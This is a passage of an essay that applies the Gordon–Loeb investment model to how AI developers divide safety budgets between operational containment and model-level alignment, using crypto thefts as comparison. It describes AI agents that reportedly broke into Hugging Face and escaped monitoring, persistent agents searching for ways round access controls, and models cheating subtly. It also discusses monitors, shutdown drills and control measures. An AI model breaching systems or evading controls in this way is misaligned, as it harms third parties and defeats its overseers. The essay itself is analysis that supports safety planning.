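The fourth million just pays for itself on the safer database but not on the other, which started with four times the expected loss. So the company spends $4 million on the safer database and $3 million on the other.

Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of S, the best outlay is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the company would otherwise expect. A third family, which they mention in a footnote, makes it easier to see where the number comes from. Suppose spending z reduces an expected loss E to E × exp(−z/c), so that every c dollars remove about 63 percent of whatever risk is left. The best outlay is then

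z = c × ln(E ÷ c)

With an expected loss of $100 million, the company should spend about $5 million if c is $1 million, $23 million if c is $10 million, and $37 million if c is $37 million. If c is $100 million, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar. The company should therefore spend less on problems that are very cheap or very expensive to reduce than on those in between.

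The 37 percent rule has exceptions. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper about a planning tool, links the rule to breach functions that are "log-convex", meaning each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives cases where the best outlay approaches 50 percent of the expected loss, or nearly 100 percent if one technical requirement is dropped. In the simplest case, enough spending removes the threat completely.

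The original Gordon–Loeb model also treats the threat as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and rewards, and finds that spending based on the original model is then generally too low. The group that attacked Binance seems closer to this kind of attacker than to a fixed threat.

Two further limits matter more for AI. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company cares only about its average loss. They excluded catastrophic losses because few people would treat a small chance of ruin that way. They also counted only the company's own losses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. If a developer expects to lose $10 million itself and to cost other people $90 million, the 37 percent ceiling on spending is $3.7 million when only its own losses count and $37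 million when everyone's do.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The same reasoning can divide a fixed budget between two risks. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer faces an 8 percent annual risk of serious harm from operational failures and a 2 percent risk from model failures. It has 20 units to spend, x of them on operations and the rest on model-level safety, and c is 10 for both:

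remaining risk = 8 × exp(−x/10) + 2 × exp(−(20 − x)/10)

The total is lowest when the next unit would remove the same amount of risk from either side. That happens at x = 10 + 5 × ln 4, or about 16.9 units, which is 85 percent of the budget. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Best share for operations | Remaining annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 2.9% |
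| Operational spending works ten times more slowly (c = 100) | 49% | 8.0% |
| Model-level spending works ten times more slowly (c = 100) | 100% | 3.1% |
| Budget of 10 units | 100% | 4.9% |
| Budget of 100 units | 57% | 0.05% |
| A model failure does ten times as much harm | 27% | 5.1% |

Operational failures cause 80 percent of the initial risk in every row, but the best share of spending for operations ranges from 27 to 100 percent. That share depends partly on the size of the budget. All of a small budget should go to reducing the larger risk, but enough spending can reduce that risk until the other is just as pressing.

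Some errors in the split add little risk. In the original example, a developer that copied the 80 percent share would have almost exactly the same risk as at the best split. If operational spending worked ten times more slowly and the developer still put 85 percent into operations, the remaining risk would be 8.2 percent instead of 8.0. Misjudging severity is much worse. If a model failure did ten times as much harm, putting 85 percent into operations would leave about 74 percent more expected harm than the best split. A developer unsure of its inputs should therefore probably first estimate how much harm each kind of failure could do.

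There is little evidence about c at AI developers. One clue is that OpenAI measured a hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure when it added ChatGPT's usual software to its tests. Under the formula, a hundredfold reduction requires spending 4.6 × c, so if adding the software cost one unit, c was about 0.2. But this result covers one kind of misbehaviour at one company, and the next hundredfold reduction could cost far more.

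The best split also changes over time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts. In its simulations, a budget adjusted after each attack did better than a fixed one. Bitget's theft came five weeks before Binance's, so an annual budget would have been adjusted too late.

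### Where the comparison with crypto breaks down

Developers can sometimes prove that a smart contract will never break a particular rule, as Cetus probably could have done with its overflow check. Such a proof can remove one risk entirely for a limited price, as in Willemson's simplest case. Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will never deceive its users, and training and testing only make bad behaviour rarer. This leaves more risk in the model, so a developer needs both better training methods and stronger containment, even though getting less certainty for the money could justify spending less on model-level safety.

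Outsiders caused the harm in the ten thefts, but a misaligned AI model can cause harm from inside, and it can get better at evading safeguards with each new version. The two risks in the budget example are then no longer separate, because a more capable model also makes operational failures more likely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's decision about where to put an operational safeguard thus depended on an inaccurate model-level measurement.

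Nobody can add up AI harms the way analysts add up stolen money, and many of these harms probably go unrecorded. A developer that bases its budget on recorded incidents will therefore spend too little on guarding against harms that nobody notices, such as a model cheating subtly or someone copying its weights undetected.

Finally, attackers have been testing smart contracts for years, with large sums as the reward. This has made some kinds of error well known, though it did not protect Balancer. It may be one reason that losses from code flaws are now a smaller share of DeFi's assets than in 2022. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models every few months, and one model's safe record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Crypto's low losses from code may partly reflect work that AI developers have not yet done on their models, so those losses are a poor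 reason to neglect model-level safety.

### The case for more operational safety

The public debate is mostly about where safety measures belong, not how much to spend on each. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue that safety is not a property of a model. In a passage the Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes, they compare making an AI model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things. The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. Their argument supports defences outside the model, but it concerns misuse by people and does not directly address a model that attacks systems nobody asked it to attack.

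*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, goes further and calls alignment a buzzword rather than a feasible safety goal. If that were right, spending on alignment would remove very little risk, and nearly all the money should go to containment. But alignment could still be worth improving even if it can't be fully achieved, just as companies benefit from reducing phishing even though they can't eliminate it.

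The Hugging Face break-in suggests a stronger argument, though OpenAI does not use it to defend a particular split of spending. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full extent of their hacking skills. A developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack. Because the developer deliberately weakens the model-level safeguards for such tests, the test environment has to contain whatever the model does.

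Operational measures are also often quick to adopt. A developer can require a second approver this month, while research on AI deception may take years and fail. This is a reason to spend the first part of a budget on operational measures, but probably not all of it, because only a limited number of them are cheap.

### The case for more model-level safety

No developer appears to have argued publicly that model-level work should get the larger share, so the case for it here is largely inferred from OpenAI's statements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If so, operational safety will depend on models behaving as intended. A monitor that shares the faults of the model it watches may overlook the same problems. Better training would then improve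 both the model and its monitors.

The persistence that makes an AI agent useful can also make it hard to contain. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. A persistent agent blocked by an access control may keep looking for a way around it. Adding controls helps, but an agent that runs millions of times will test them far more often than any human attacker could, so reducing its tendency to try is very valuable.

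A model's good behaviour also persists wherever the model is used, including in customers' systems that the developer cannot monitor. This safeguard works for ordinary customers but much less well for thieves, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

### The case for rejecting the division

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on what a general model might do anywhere with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people will use it. For example, a self-driving car may be safe on some roads and at some speeds but not at others. By the same reasoning, the danger OpenAI's agents posed depended on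 the software around them.

People also draw the line between technical and operational safeguards in different places. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups the monitoring of users with model- and system-level measures, and sets aside organizational security, governance and safety culture. By the definitions used here, monitoring is operational. OpenAI's new monitoring system would be hard to classify under either scheme, because it begins with detectors that read the model's internal activity as the model produces each token (a word or part of a word), and building those detectors takes research on models.

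OpenAI now plans for technical and operational safeguards together. Its August statement lists monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaviour in one document.

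The budget formula gives some support to this view. It adds the two risks, as if each could cause harm alone. If harm occurs only when the model misbehaves and the containment also fails, the risks multiply instead, and with exponential returns the initial 8 and 2 percent no longer affect the best split. The money should go to whichever side improves faster per dollar. Real incidents are probably a mixture of the two cases, since a stolen password can do damage even if the model behaves perfectly.

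A company that calls safety a single problem still has to decide which teams get money, but it can compare individual projects rather than categories. It is hard to judge whether a particular monitor would remove more risk than a particular training experiment, but easier than judging whether operations deserve 60 or 70 percent of the spending. It would be sensible to start by funding both cheap operational measures that are plainly missing and long research projects on model behaviour, because a developer cannot buy the results of that research quickly when it needs them.

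### Practices worth having under any split

Some of the practices missing in the crypto cases would be useful to an AI developer however it thought spending should be divided. One is that releases should need approval from someone who has separate evidence and can say no. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leaders who want to release a model can therefore overrule the group unless the board stops them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outsiders depend less on a successful release, but they see company secrets, take up staff time, and can cost the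 company weeks of sales if they raise a serious objection. They also add little if they rely entirely on tests that the company chose.

Permissions should expire unless someone renews them. Sky Mavis's forgotten right to sign for Axie DAO would then have ended automatically. OpenAI says it has been reducing "standing privileges", meaning access that people or programs keep when they aren't using it. Renewals do interrupt work. If 500 engineers each renew four permissions a month and each renewal takes three minutes, they spend a total of 100 hours a month on renewals. Engineers may also begin renewing everything without thinking, so it helps to let unused permissions lapse by default.

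The Binance theft suggests that internal AI tools should have access only to what their current task requires. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the theft was the first large incident to show publicly what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a temporary simulated computer, and says this "costs nothing". The software may be free, but using it takes working time. OpenAI says stronger isolation of its research systems took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Many projects involving its Astra models were still on hold in mid-August while it moved them to safer environments. A restricted coding assistant will also sometimes fail at a task because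 it cannot access the file it needs.

Developers should delay steps that they cannot reverse. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. A week between final approval and publication would give staff time to object, much as a timelock would have at Drift. A model that stays on the developer's own servers needs less delay, because the developer can restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Giving an agent access to outside systems falls between these two cases. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Delays like these leave expensive teams waiting and give competitors time to catch up. Like timelocks, these delays should not apply to emergency steps such as shutting a model down or reducing its access.

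AI developers need to rehearse shutdowns. Binance had to work out how to cancel the attacker's access while the theft was under way. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised an earlier version of the framework for including "safety drills". By November 2026, OpenAI could stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

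Somebody still has to give the instruction to pause. Under rules it described in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The two steps could take an hour, and the Drift thief needed only 12 minutes. According to the Japanese report, OpenAI now also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Bitget's alarm did not trigger an automatic response of this kind.

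Drills and monitoring both use computing power. If a training run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a drill that stops it for an hour costs $100,000. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but that overstates it, because the monitoring doesn't cover everything the company runs.

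Developers should publish post-mortems, including for failures that outsiders would not otherwise discover. A post-mortem can lead to lawsuits and embarrass staff. It can also help attackers find weaknesses, so a company may need to fix the fault before publishing the details. Most of the benefit goes to other companies, which can avoid the same mistake, so each developer has a reason to publish too little, just as it has a reason to spend too little on preventing harm to others.

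A useful post-mortem also depends on employees admitting what they did. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports running something they shouldn't have while job hunting. The promise costs almost no money, but managers have to keep it even when the mistake has been very expensive.
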